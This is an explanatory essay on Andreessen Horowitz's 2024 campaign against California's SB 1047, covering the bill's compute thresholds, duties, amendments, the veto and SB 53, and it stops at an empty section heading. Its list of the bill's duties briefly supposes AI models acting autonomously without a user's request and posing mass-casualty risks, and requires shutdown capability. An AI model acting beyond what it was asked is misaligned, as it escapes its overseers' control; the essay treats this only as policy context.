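# Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 campaign against California's SB 1047

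## What SB 1047 would have required, and the case on each side

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have placed safety duties on the companies training the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democrat representing San Francisco in the State Senate, introduced it on February 7, 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), lists three advocacy groups as co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Business groups opposed the bill early. In April, CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, called the bill's requirements confusing and infeasible and argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government.

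Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, came to lead the opposition. The firm buys stakes in young companies, so it had a direct interest in how California treated AI startups. Two of its partners, Martin Casado and Anjney Midha, argued its case in public. Both houses passed the bill in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29 (Foley & Lardner, 2024). Wiener's later AI transparency law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026.

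### Which models the bill covered

Most of the duties fell on the developer of a "covered model", a term defined partly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is a rough measure of a model's scale. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, compared it to the steel in a car, which separates a sedan from a truck but gives little direct information about what either can do. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. That cost was the price of the computing power at average cloud rates when training began, as the developer reasonably assessed it.

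The 10^26 figure is a total number of operations. The bill separately defined a "computing cluster" by speed, as networked machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster that just met this definition would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to cross the threshold. It would take longer in practice because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same 10^26 figure, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The European Union had set a threshold ten times lower. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), estimated in June that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the compute the bill required for coverage.

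Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and usually costs a small fraction of the original training. The Assembly committee cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens (short chunks of text). It compared this with OpenAI's guidance, which suggested that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth as many.

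Only fine-tuning on a far larger scale would have created a new covered model and given the person doing it a developer's duties. The final text set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million. It defined a "covered model derivative" as a copy of a covered model that was unmodified, combined with other software, modified by means other than fine-tuning, or fine-tuned with fewer operations than the threshold. Because the $10 million minimum also applied to that last category, a copy fine-tuned for less money fell under neither definition on a literal reading. This looks like a drafting error.

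Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the models. Both sides in 2024 generally called these open-weight models "open source". Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models.

### The duties of a developer

The bill aimed at "critical harms". These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them; and other harms of comparable gravity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Under the California Legislature's final text, a developer of a covered model would have had to:

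1. Protect the model, before training began, against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by expert and well-funded attackers.
2. Write a safety and security protocol, also before training, setting out the testing procedure, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a redacted copy.
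3. Test the model before release for its ability to cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.
4. Be able to carry out a "full shutdown", halting training and every copy or derivative under the developer's control. This capability too had to exist before training started.
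5. Hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2026, and publish a redacted version of the report.
6. Report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Theft of the weights counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, and so did autonomous behavior that no user had requested.
7. Answer to the Attorney General in court. Where a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the $100 million line, that means about $10 million and $30 million.

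The bill would also have required a senior executive to sign a yearly statement of compliance. It would have protected whistleblowers and required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It would have set up a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, though that part depended on the legislature funding it.

### How the text changed

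Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March 20 and August 22, five times in each house, by the dates in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). These are the versions that matter for the later arguments:

| Version (2024) | Models covered | Safety standard | Perjury | Frontier Model Division | Power to sue before any harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 7: introduction | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance; no cost test | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Yes | New office in the Department of Technology | Yes, including for fines |
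| May 21: Senate passage, 32 to 1 | As in February | As in February | Yes | As in February | Yes, including for fines |
| June 5: amendment | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; "similar performance" dropped | "Reasonable assurance" of no hazardous capability | Yes | As in February | Yes, including for fines |
| June 20: amendment | Adds models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Moves to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | Yes, including for fines |
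| July 3: amendment | As on June 20 | As on June 20 | Yes | As on June 20 | Yes, including for fines; Labor Commissioner may sue too |
| August 19 and 22: amendments | Fine-tuned models count only if the fine-tuning also cost over $10 million | "Reasonable care" | No | Abolished | For court orders; main fines need harm or imminent risk |
| August 28 and 29: final passage | As on August 22 | As on August 22 | No | Abolished | As on August 22 |

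The early versions relied on self-certification. Under the introduced text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer could certify before training that a model would have no hazardous capability, and so avoid most of the bill's other duties. The developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury. By the time of the Senate vote, the same penalty applied to the developer's annual certificate of compliance, as the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show. The Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22, since a developer has to train a model in order to test it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found it confusing to assess a model that did not yet exist. The committee's June 20 amendments removed the exemption, which left every developer of a covered model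 subject to the full set of duties.

The same amendments let the Frontier Model Division, the proposed oversight office, revise both compute thresholds starting in 2027. The committee reasoned that nobody yet knew how much training makes a model dangerous, or how much fine-tuning makes a safe one unsafe. Only the legislature could change the $100 million figure.

The Attorney General's powers changed less than the rest of the bill until August. Under the introduced bill, a court could impose a fine without finding any harm, but it needed to find harm or an imminent risk before it could issue an injunction or order a developer to delete a model. The two committees' accounts of the March and June texts describe nearly identical remedies. Nathan Calvin, writing on behalf of a co-sponsor in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained that the August amendments would limit civil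 penalties for developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. The final text kept smaller penalties, without that condition, for cloud operators, auditors and retaliation against whistleblowers. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred. Calvin described the bar for an injunction as high, because California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

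Calvin also listed the removal of the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division. Developers would submit statements of compliance to the Attorney General, under existing law on false filings. The Government Operations Agency would take over the Division's main tasks, and a nine-member board would approve the agency's rules. The Assembly passed this version 48 to 16 on August 28, according to FastDemocracy, and the Senate agreed to it the next day.

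The two sides were therefore often arguing over different versions of the bill. The firm published Midha's interview on June 19, and the interview's introduction refers to "hazardous capabilities", a term that the committee's amendments largely replaced when they entered the bill the next day. Wiener published his rebuttal on July 1, when the June 20 text was current, and a16z replied on August 2, when the July 3 text was current. This exchange took place before the bill took the form that reached Newsom.

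### The case for the bill

Wiener told the Assembly committee that SB 1047 was a chance to apply the lessons of the past decade, when new technology had grown unchecked and nobody had evaluated or reduced its risks. He wanted guardrails on only the largest systems. MultiState quoted him in June arguing that the bill would leave "startups free to innovate without any new burdens", and CalCompute was meant to give startups and researchers computing power they could not otherwise afford. Fortune (2024) reported that he would have preferred a federal law, but thought that Congress was slow to regulate technology and that California had a responsibility to lead in its absence. When the Assembly passed the bill, he declared that "innovation and safety can go hand in hand" (Andrews, *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*).

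Supporters also argued that the bill would turn existing promises into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the required risk assessments broadly matched both national and international guidelines and the procedures that developers "already claim to implement". If so, the bill should have cost the large labs little. To explain why a law was still needed, the committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that their employers had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. It also quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which warned that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm.

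### The case against it

Midha thought the bill regulated the wrong thing, and offered three principles in its place.

Opponents argued that the law should regulate the misuse of models, not the models themselves. MultiState called SB 1047 the clearest legislative example of model-level regulation, meaning rules for those who build a model, not those who use it or sell products made with it. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer". He regarded models as neutral tools, no different in kind from databases, and compared the bill to holding a carmaker liable for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. He also argued that any fixed compute threshold would become outdated, because better algorithms and cheaper computing would soon allow models well below 10^26 operations to match the abilities of those above it. The Chamber of Commerce coalition similarly complained that the bill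 regulated the technology itself and not its high-risk applications.

His second principle was to put AI security ahead of AI "safety". He used "security" to mean defense against people who use AI to make familiar attacks, such as targeted phishing, deepfakes and misinformation, faster and larger. He wanted the government to invest in defensive AI and equip its agencies to keep up. He used "safety" to mean the fear that models would go rogue or build weapons of mass destruction, which he considered highly unlikely and largely science fiction. Much of the dispute is about how likely such catastrophes are. The bill's testing and shutdown requirements were designed for them, so someone who gives them almost no weight will see only the burdens.

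The third principle was to speed up open source. Midha credited open publication with the current generation of AI. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI built on it. Companies such as Mistral and Facebook had since released their models' weights, which let startups build on models they could never have afforded to train. He also thought open development, shared between the United States and its allies, could help them stay ahead of rival countries that were not slowing down.

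## How Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill

### The June appeal to founders

Midha made this case on the firm's podcast before he made it in print. On June 6, 2024, sixteen days after the Senate vote, a16z released an episode in which he discussed the bill with Derrick Harris, one of the firm's editors. Midha and Harris (2024), in *California's Senate Bill 1047*, admitted that the bill had drawn little attention until the Senate passed it, and asked listeners to "read the bill and spread the word". The June 19 interview was an edited version of the same conversation. At the end, Midha told founders and engineers to read the bill, call their Assembly member to ask for a no vote in August, and post about it on Twitter, where he thought many legislators paid attention.

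Midha said the bill had "blindsided" founders and investors, and Casado later complained that its backers had kept it "pretty secret until pretty late". But Wiener had published a detailed outline in September 2023 to invite comments, and he says he approached Y Combinator, the startup incubator, that year. These dates don't support the charge of secrecy, and it seems more likely that few venture capitalists were following California's legislature.

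The firm's open letter, published in late June, warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage both investment and small business (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). A separate letter from startup founders, organized by Y Combinator, claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Midha made a looser claim, saying that no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance the technology.

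### Wiener's letter and the firm's reply

On July 1, Wiener answered Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz in a letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He said he was responding to "letters, podcasts, social media posts, a website". He praised the two organizations as respected and talented, but accused them of "highly inflammatory distortions" and called the jail claim a scare tactic. He also complained that neither had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill, and invited them to do so while he could still amend it.

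Most of the statements he quoted in the letter were Y Combinator's. He quoted a16z by name only once, on civil and criminal liability, and elsewhere wrote that the firm had made "similar claims". Anyone reading the letter quickly could think that a16z had written the line about going to jail.

Wiener compared the fight to the gang war in *West Side Story* and told Goldman, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is." At a Y Combinator event in July, startup founders grilled him, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, turned up unannounced to attack the bill, according to the news report *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024).

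Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, signed its formal reply, a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), dated August 2. The 14-page reply has 42 footnotes, and much of it resembles a legal brief. Ramaswamy called Wiener's aims laudable but disputed his reading of the bill on seven points, and he warned that opponents could challenge the law in court for burdening trade between states. He also objected to Wiener's "characterization of us as fearmongers". Wiener had not used that word, but he had used the similar phrase "scare tactic".

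Ramaswamy urged Wiener to reconsider the perjury provision and offered to keep talking. He did not propose replacement text or say how else California should guard against the catastrophes the bill addressed, which left Wiener's request from a month earlier largely unanswered.

### What the firm had at stake

Ramaswamy openly acknowledged the firm's business interest and presented it as a source of expertise. a16z had more than $35 billion in committed capital, and its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. He wrote that several of those companies had each raised well over $100 million to train their models.

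The firm publicly presented itself as the defender of "little tech". In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, an article for *The Nation*, Lovely (2024) objected that it had also invested in OpenAI and in Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, had Marc Andreessen on its board. OpenAI and Meta both opposed the bill. The firm therefore had money or influence both in small companies that build on freely available models and in large ones that train models. That makes "little tech" a poor description of whose interests were involved, though it doesn't refute the firm's arguments about startups.

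Casado described his own part as personal. On a podcast in August, he said that neither Andreessen nor Horowitz had told him to speak out, and that he had last been politically active some 25 years earlier, when governments wanted to restrict encryption. That may well be true, but it explains little about the wider campaign, which also involved the firm's chief lawyer and hired lobbyists.

Opponents raised similar suspicions about the bill's supporters. Casado described a "big funding apparatus" of billionaires worried about existential risk. Other critics accused Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, of a conflict of interest because he held equity in an AI company. Hendrycks gave up the stake, worth about $20 million, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill.

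### Allies, op-eds and lobbyists

Casado and Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the argument in an op-ed in *The Economist*. Lovely reported that people from a16z and its portfolio companies also wrote in the *Financial Times* and *Fortune*. He quoted a complaint from the firm's side about an "unobtainable requirement" to certify that models "cannot be used to cause harm".

The most influential op-ed came from someone outside the firm, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor often called the godmother of AI. On August 6, she argued in *Fortune* (2024) that the bill would "shackle open-source development" and punish developers for misuse that they could not predict. Andreessen Horowitz had recently invested in Li's startup, which was worth about a billion dollars. Lovely pointed out that *Fortune* did not mention the investment, and he accused Li of "parroting" the firm's talking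 points. Readers should have known about this conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that the firm requested or shaped the article, and plenty of academics with no such tie shared Li's view.

Members of Congress cited Li's op-ed in a letter against the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited both Li and the letter when she came out against it. OpenAI then cited the opposition of Pelosi and the other members in its own letter. The congressional group included Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, all Democrats from the Bay Area or nearby. They wrote to Newsom on August 15 that methods for understanding AI risk were "still in their infancy", and that the bill focused on extreme scenarios while largely ignoring deepfakes and misinformation, as Roll Call (2024) reported. In a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, Democrats on the House Science Committee added that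 people could still release modified models in another state, and Californians could download them from there. Lofgren also contacted state legislators directly before a key vote.

Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely wrote in *Lies and deception* that a16z had hired "one of Gavin Newsom's closest advisors" as a lobbyist, but they did not name the adviser or give a fee. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* lends this some support. It reports that opponents of the bill hired prominent lobbying firms, "some of whose principals have ties to Newsom", but does not say which opponent hired which firm, or for how much.

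### The charge of dishonesty

Hashim and Lovely accused a16z of building its campaign on "misleading claims and outright lies". They mainly cited Midha's statement that developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. They are right that this was false, because when a16z published the interview, the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. But they also claimed that the bill had "only ever" required reasonable assurance. Until June 5, it had required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which is more demanding but still well short of proof.

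They also classed as a falsehood the firm's warning that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, but their case for this was weaker. Brookings' critique of the opponents' claims, *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), found Li's version of the same warning "more ambiguous", because the bill's text that summer was unclear about models that had left the developer's control. But it concluded that Ramaswamy had misconstrued the bill's definition of a developer when he claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs".

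Critics were less inclined to be charitable because the firm had made a disputed claim about AI the year before. In November 2023 it sent President Biden an open letter claiming that researchers had "resolved" the black-box problem, the difficulty of explaining why an AI model produces a given output. Casado made much the same claim in a written statement to the Senate. A Google DeepMind researcher who led work on this problem called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Casado later retracted it, but according to Hashim and Lovely he kept it pinned to the top of his Twitter page for months afterward.

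Lying means saying something one knows to be false, and nobody has produced evidence of what Midha or Ramaswamy believed. Hashim and Lovely inferred intent from the firm's financial interest and the number of errors. Carelessness would also explain many of the errors, particularly since legislators amended the bill twice in June alone. But it is a poor excuse for a false claim about the bill's central requirement, made in an interview in which everyone else was told to read the bill.

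### The August amendments and the vote

The amendments of August 19 and 22 addressed several of Ramaswamy's complaints, including those about perjury and the Frontier Model Division. They also limited the shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control. Other critics, especially the AI company Anthropic, had asked for some of the same changes, so Andreessen Horowitz can't be given sole credit for them.

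The August amendments did not appear to satisfy Casado. He discussed the new text on a podcast hosted by Aarthi Ramamurthy and Sriram Krishnan, a colleague at a16z who said openly that he opposed the bill. Krishnan released the episode, *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, as the Assembly voted on August 28, but they had recorded it the week before. Casado called the bill "such a moving target" that he preferred to describe its spirit. He said that every founder he had spoken to opposed it. He also called Wiener a "rogue politician" and said he had met the founders' objections with "100% deaf ears", a claim the amendments plainly contradicted.

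Casado was also selective about whose opinion counted. He dismissed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers who supported the bill, as Canadian academics who would not have to live with the consequences. He then cited Yann LeCun as an opponent, conceding that LeCun wasn't in California either but arguing that his employer, Meta, was. Casado came closer than Ramaswamy to offering a counterproposal. He wanted to fund research into what AI adds to existing risks and, in the meantime, to regulate particular uses, such as deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.

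The campaign had failed to stop the bill in the legislature. Krishnan wrote that the bill had passed "with minimum votes", but the recorded tally was 48 to 16, and it needed only 41 votes to pass. He may have seen an early count.

Opponents then appealed to the governor in an open letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, which listed 228 signatures by mid-September, at least four of them duplicates. Stoica's name came first. Two a16z partners, Jack Soslow and Angela Strange, also signed, as did the chief technology officer of the firm's cryptocurrency arm. One long sentence in the letter, about a "downstream chilling effect" on AI investment and small business, matches one in the firm's June letter almost word for word. Whoever drafted the appeal either worked from a16z's text or also wrote it.

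### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his message he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait" before acting, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also said the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

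Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone actually believed the bill covered too few models. But Casado had made half of that argument on the podcast a month earlier, when he said that size had no connection to risk and that a small model trained on sensitive data for one purpose would be far more dangerous than a large general one. He concluded that the state should regulate uses of AI. Newsom's reasoning, taken at face value, pointed toward a law covering more models than SB 1047 did, which nobody at a16z wanted. The overlap between Casado's and Newsom's arguments shows only that the firm's argument about size was in circulation when Newsom decided. Roll Call reported that Andreessen publicly thanked Newsom for choosing growth and the "freedom to compute".

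### How much the campaign mattered

In December 2024, Casado said in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) that a venture capitalist "should be a voice" in such a debate but should not lead it. "But in that case I was actually driving the conversation," he said. This is a fair description of the public argument, in which allies and critics agreed that the firm was prominent. Ng, in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, thanked Casado for organizing "significant community efforts", and Hashim and Lovely thought no voice against the bill had been louder.

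There is less evidence that a16z decided the bill's outcome than that it drove the conversation. Ng thanked many people, including LeCun, Garry Tan of Y Combinator, and Li and her Stanford institute, who "connected with politicians". OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Pelosi was close to Newsom. Astral Codex Ten reported that Ron Conway, an investor who also fought the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election, and judged that a16z was "maybe not the one with the most political clout".

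Newsom may not have needed much persuading. Shortly before the veto, he told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that California dominated AI and he did not want to lose that lead. He had used a similar argument to reject limits on self-driving trucks. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* ranks the veto among his least surprising decisions of the year, and quotes the investor Kim-Mai Cutler, who thought he was unlikely to sign anything with "that much organized local opposition". But Californians favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

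Newsom seems likely to have vetoed the bill even without a16z's campaign, since he also faced pressure from the large AI companies, Pelosi and several of his own donors. The firm probably turned a bill that had passed the Senate almost unnoticed into a cause for startup founders, giving the other opponents a more sympathetic group to speak for than Google or Meta. It may also have helped weaken the text. Brookings thought that misrepresentations by opponents, including a16z, had likely contributed to the removal of "reasonable assurance".

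### SB 53 and the move to Washington

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he promised new guardrails and appointed a group of experts that included Li. Supporters of the bill objected to her role. She replied that if founding a startup was a conflict of interest, the large companies that already had the most influence had one too. According to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, the group's 52-page report called for more transparency and independent scrutiny of AI models, and noted that their abilities had improved quickly since the veto.

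Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice. It requires the largest developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Analysts in the California Assembly noted that, unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. In response to opposition, legislators dropped a plan for independent audits and raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. The law still relies on a compute threshold, which he had criticized a year earlier. This suggests that he had been more concerned about the burden on developers than about how SB 1047 determined which models to cover.

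The firm responded less forcefully to SB 53 than to SB 1047. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, a16z published a blog post about state AI bills that *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* describes as vague. It lobbied harder in New York. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) found that a16z and Y Combinator backed a "lobbying blitz" to persuade Governor Kathy Hochul to veto a similar safety bill. She signed a version of it, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

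Casado had hoped that academics would take over the debate. Instead, his firm became more involved and moved much of its effort to Washington, where Republicans in Congress had proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that by February 2026, the firm's chief lobbyist there, Collin McCune, was regularly the first outsider senior White House officials and Republican aides called about AI policy. Andreessen joined the president's council of science advisers. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, regards the seat as a way to lobby for the industry without using lobbyists. SB 53 remains in force as of early December 2026.

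## What the bill would have meant for startups

The firm's appeal to founders depended on the claim that SB 1047 would apply to companies like theirs. Wiener wrote on July 1 that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". In its August reply, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", arguing that even early-stage AI startups' training costs "routinely exceed" it and that the bill covered fine-tuning at any cost.

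### Training costs

Ramaswamy based the first point on the sums that AI startups had raised to train their models, citing a *Wall Street Journal* article about startups that had plenty of cash but often no business yet. But the bill counted only the computing power used to train a single model. A startup that raises $300 million also has to pay for staff, data licenses, failed experiments and serving customers, and it may train several models. Ramaswamy added in a footnote that even well-funded startups spend most of their money on computing, but the article he cited there was about OpenAI, which was not an early-stage company.

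Besides meeting the cost threshold, a model had to use more than 10^26 operations in training to be covered. In July 2024 the law firms Foley & Lardner and Orrick (2024) reported that no publicly known model had done so. Foley & Lardner put the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, at about half the threshold. If Google hadn't yet trained a covered model, early-stage startups were not routinely training such models.

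Wiener overstated his case too. SB 1047 had no exemption for startups, as Ramaswamy pointed out, and a young company that raised enough money to train a covered model would have had the same duties as Google. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the bill's June 18 hearing, said the bill would not create "exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models", which assumes that some startups would be covered. SB 53 later dealt with this more directly by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues.

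In June, Midha had also asked whether the $100 million threshold included data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs and human feedback, and argued that small teams lacked the resources to work this out. The June 5 version of the bill had already settled part of this by counting only the cost of computing power, which excluded salaries and data purchases. It was less clear whether a developer had to count earlier runs, and a startup close to the threshold would probably have needed a lawyer to find out.

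### Fine-tuning

Ramaswamy had a point about fine-tuning. Under the July 3 text, anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model created a new covered model, regardless of cost. Wiener was therefore wrong to say that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered." He had described the rule more accurately earlier in the same letter, when he mentioned developers who use "massive amounts of compute" for fine-tuning.

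Ramaswamy also claimed that, in practice, anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, reasoning that the definition of a covered model derivative had no threshold. But the bill placed its safety duties on the "developer", meaning a person who did the initial training of a covered model or fine-tuned one with enough computing power to reach the bill's threshold. Someone who made a smaller modification produced a derivative without becoming a developer. Derivatives mattered because the original developer had to take precautions against the harm they might cause.

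A startup that spent $1 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model would not have been a developer under the bill, so it would have had no duty to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor or file a certificate. Foley & Lardner estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in 2024. At that price, $1 million would have bought roughly 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the fine-tuning threshold. The startup would have had to spend about $30 million to become a developer.

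Two things could have changed this under the July text. The first was cheaper computing. At the rate Ramaswamy cited as Moore's law, a doubling every two years, it would have taken about ten years for $1 million to buy 3 × 10^25 operations. The second was the Frontier Model Division, which could have lowered the threshold starting in 2027. The Division would have had to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to aim at the models posing the greatest risk, contrary to Ramaswamy's claim that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on this power. But these criteria were loose, and nothing in the July text prevented the Division from choosing a threshold that an ordinary startup could reach.

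The August amendments removed this possibility by adding a $10 million minimum. Calvin emphasized that no government agency could change it. The table shows the difference the minimum made, assuming the threshold stayed at 3 × 10^25 operations.

| Spending on fine-tuning a covered model | Operations it buys | Developer under the July 3 text? | Developer under the final text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million at 2024 prices | 10^24 | No | No |
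| $40 million at 2024 prices | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| $5 million, if computing becomes ten times cheaper | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The amendments also dealt with a problem for startups that use open-weight models, which often come with an unknown amount of fine-tuning already done. Calvin explained that only a person's own fine-tuning would count toward the threshold. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which describes the amended bill, states that anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning "has no obligations under the bill".

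Brookings was therefore right that Ramaswamy had misread "developer". But its September critique described the bill with the $10 million minimum and did not mention that the text Ramaswamy was criticizing had no such minimum.

### Growth in training compute

Ramaswamy called it a "virtual certainty" that the bill's thresholds would soon cover a large number of startups. He wrote that at least three models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. His footnote names the three as Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and OpenAI's GPT-4. Those companies had trained all three from scratch, so the threshold that applied to them was 10^26 operations, and none was known to have reached it. The correct starting count was therefore zero, and fine-tuning could not have added to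 it, because that rule applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered.

Ramaswamy was right that the bill would soon apply to real models. His letter cites an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, a developer that had used 3 × 10^25 operations for its last model would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 in log(10/3) / log(4.1) ≈ 0.85 years, or about ten months. Foley & Lardner also expected models to cross the threshold within a year.

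Forecasters agreed that fixed thresholds would cover more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would pass the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. These forecasts don't show that startups would be training the models, because a few rich companies can train many models.

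Evidence from 2026 makes that look less likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed to a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to that post suggests that Anthropic's largest models probably used more than 10^26. Outsiders can't easily count the models that did, since Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. Still, if a leading AI company was training most of its models with less than 10^26 operations two years after the letter, it is very unlikely that many ordinary startups were using more.

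This evidence supports Midha's point that a fixed compute threshold would quickly become outdated. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI notes that pre-training, the first stage of training, made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI law. Developers have since relied more on other methods, such as synthetic data and training a model on another model's outputs, so compute is now a poorer indicator of what a model can do.

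Midha then inferred that the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models" and would hurt startups. But better algorithms would move a startup further below the threshold, because it could get the same abilities from less compute. Cheaper computing does let more companies reach 10^26 operations, which is why legislators added the cost test. If the price of computing halved, 10^26 operations would cost $50 million, and a developer would have to buy more than twice as many before the bill covered its model. Midha thought the cost test had "the same fundamental flaws" as the compute threshold. He argued that the costs were hard to define and that the state shouldn't regulate models at all, but neither reason explains how the bill would cover a company spending less than $100 million.

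Midha and Ramaswamy compared the bill to old limits on powerful computers. Ramaswamy wrote that export controls from the 1990s would apply to today's smartphones, and gave the speed of an iPhone 14 as 15.8 trillion operations per second. Those controls limited a machine's speed, whereas SB 1047 counted the total operations used to train a model, and that iPhone would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 of them. The comparison is a fair warning against leaving technical limits unchanged for decades, but it is little help in working out which startups this bill would have covered.

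An outdated threshold was a bigger problem for Wiener. He had defended the 10^26 cutoff as a way to exclude models that, on the evidence at the time, could not cause critical harm. By 2026 it would also have excluded some of the most capable models. Even if state officials had lowered the compute threshold, the bill would still not have covered a powerful model that cost less than $100 million to train. In hindsight, Newsom's complaint about a false sense of security looks stronger than the firm's warning about startups.

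### Perjury and prison

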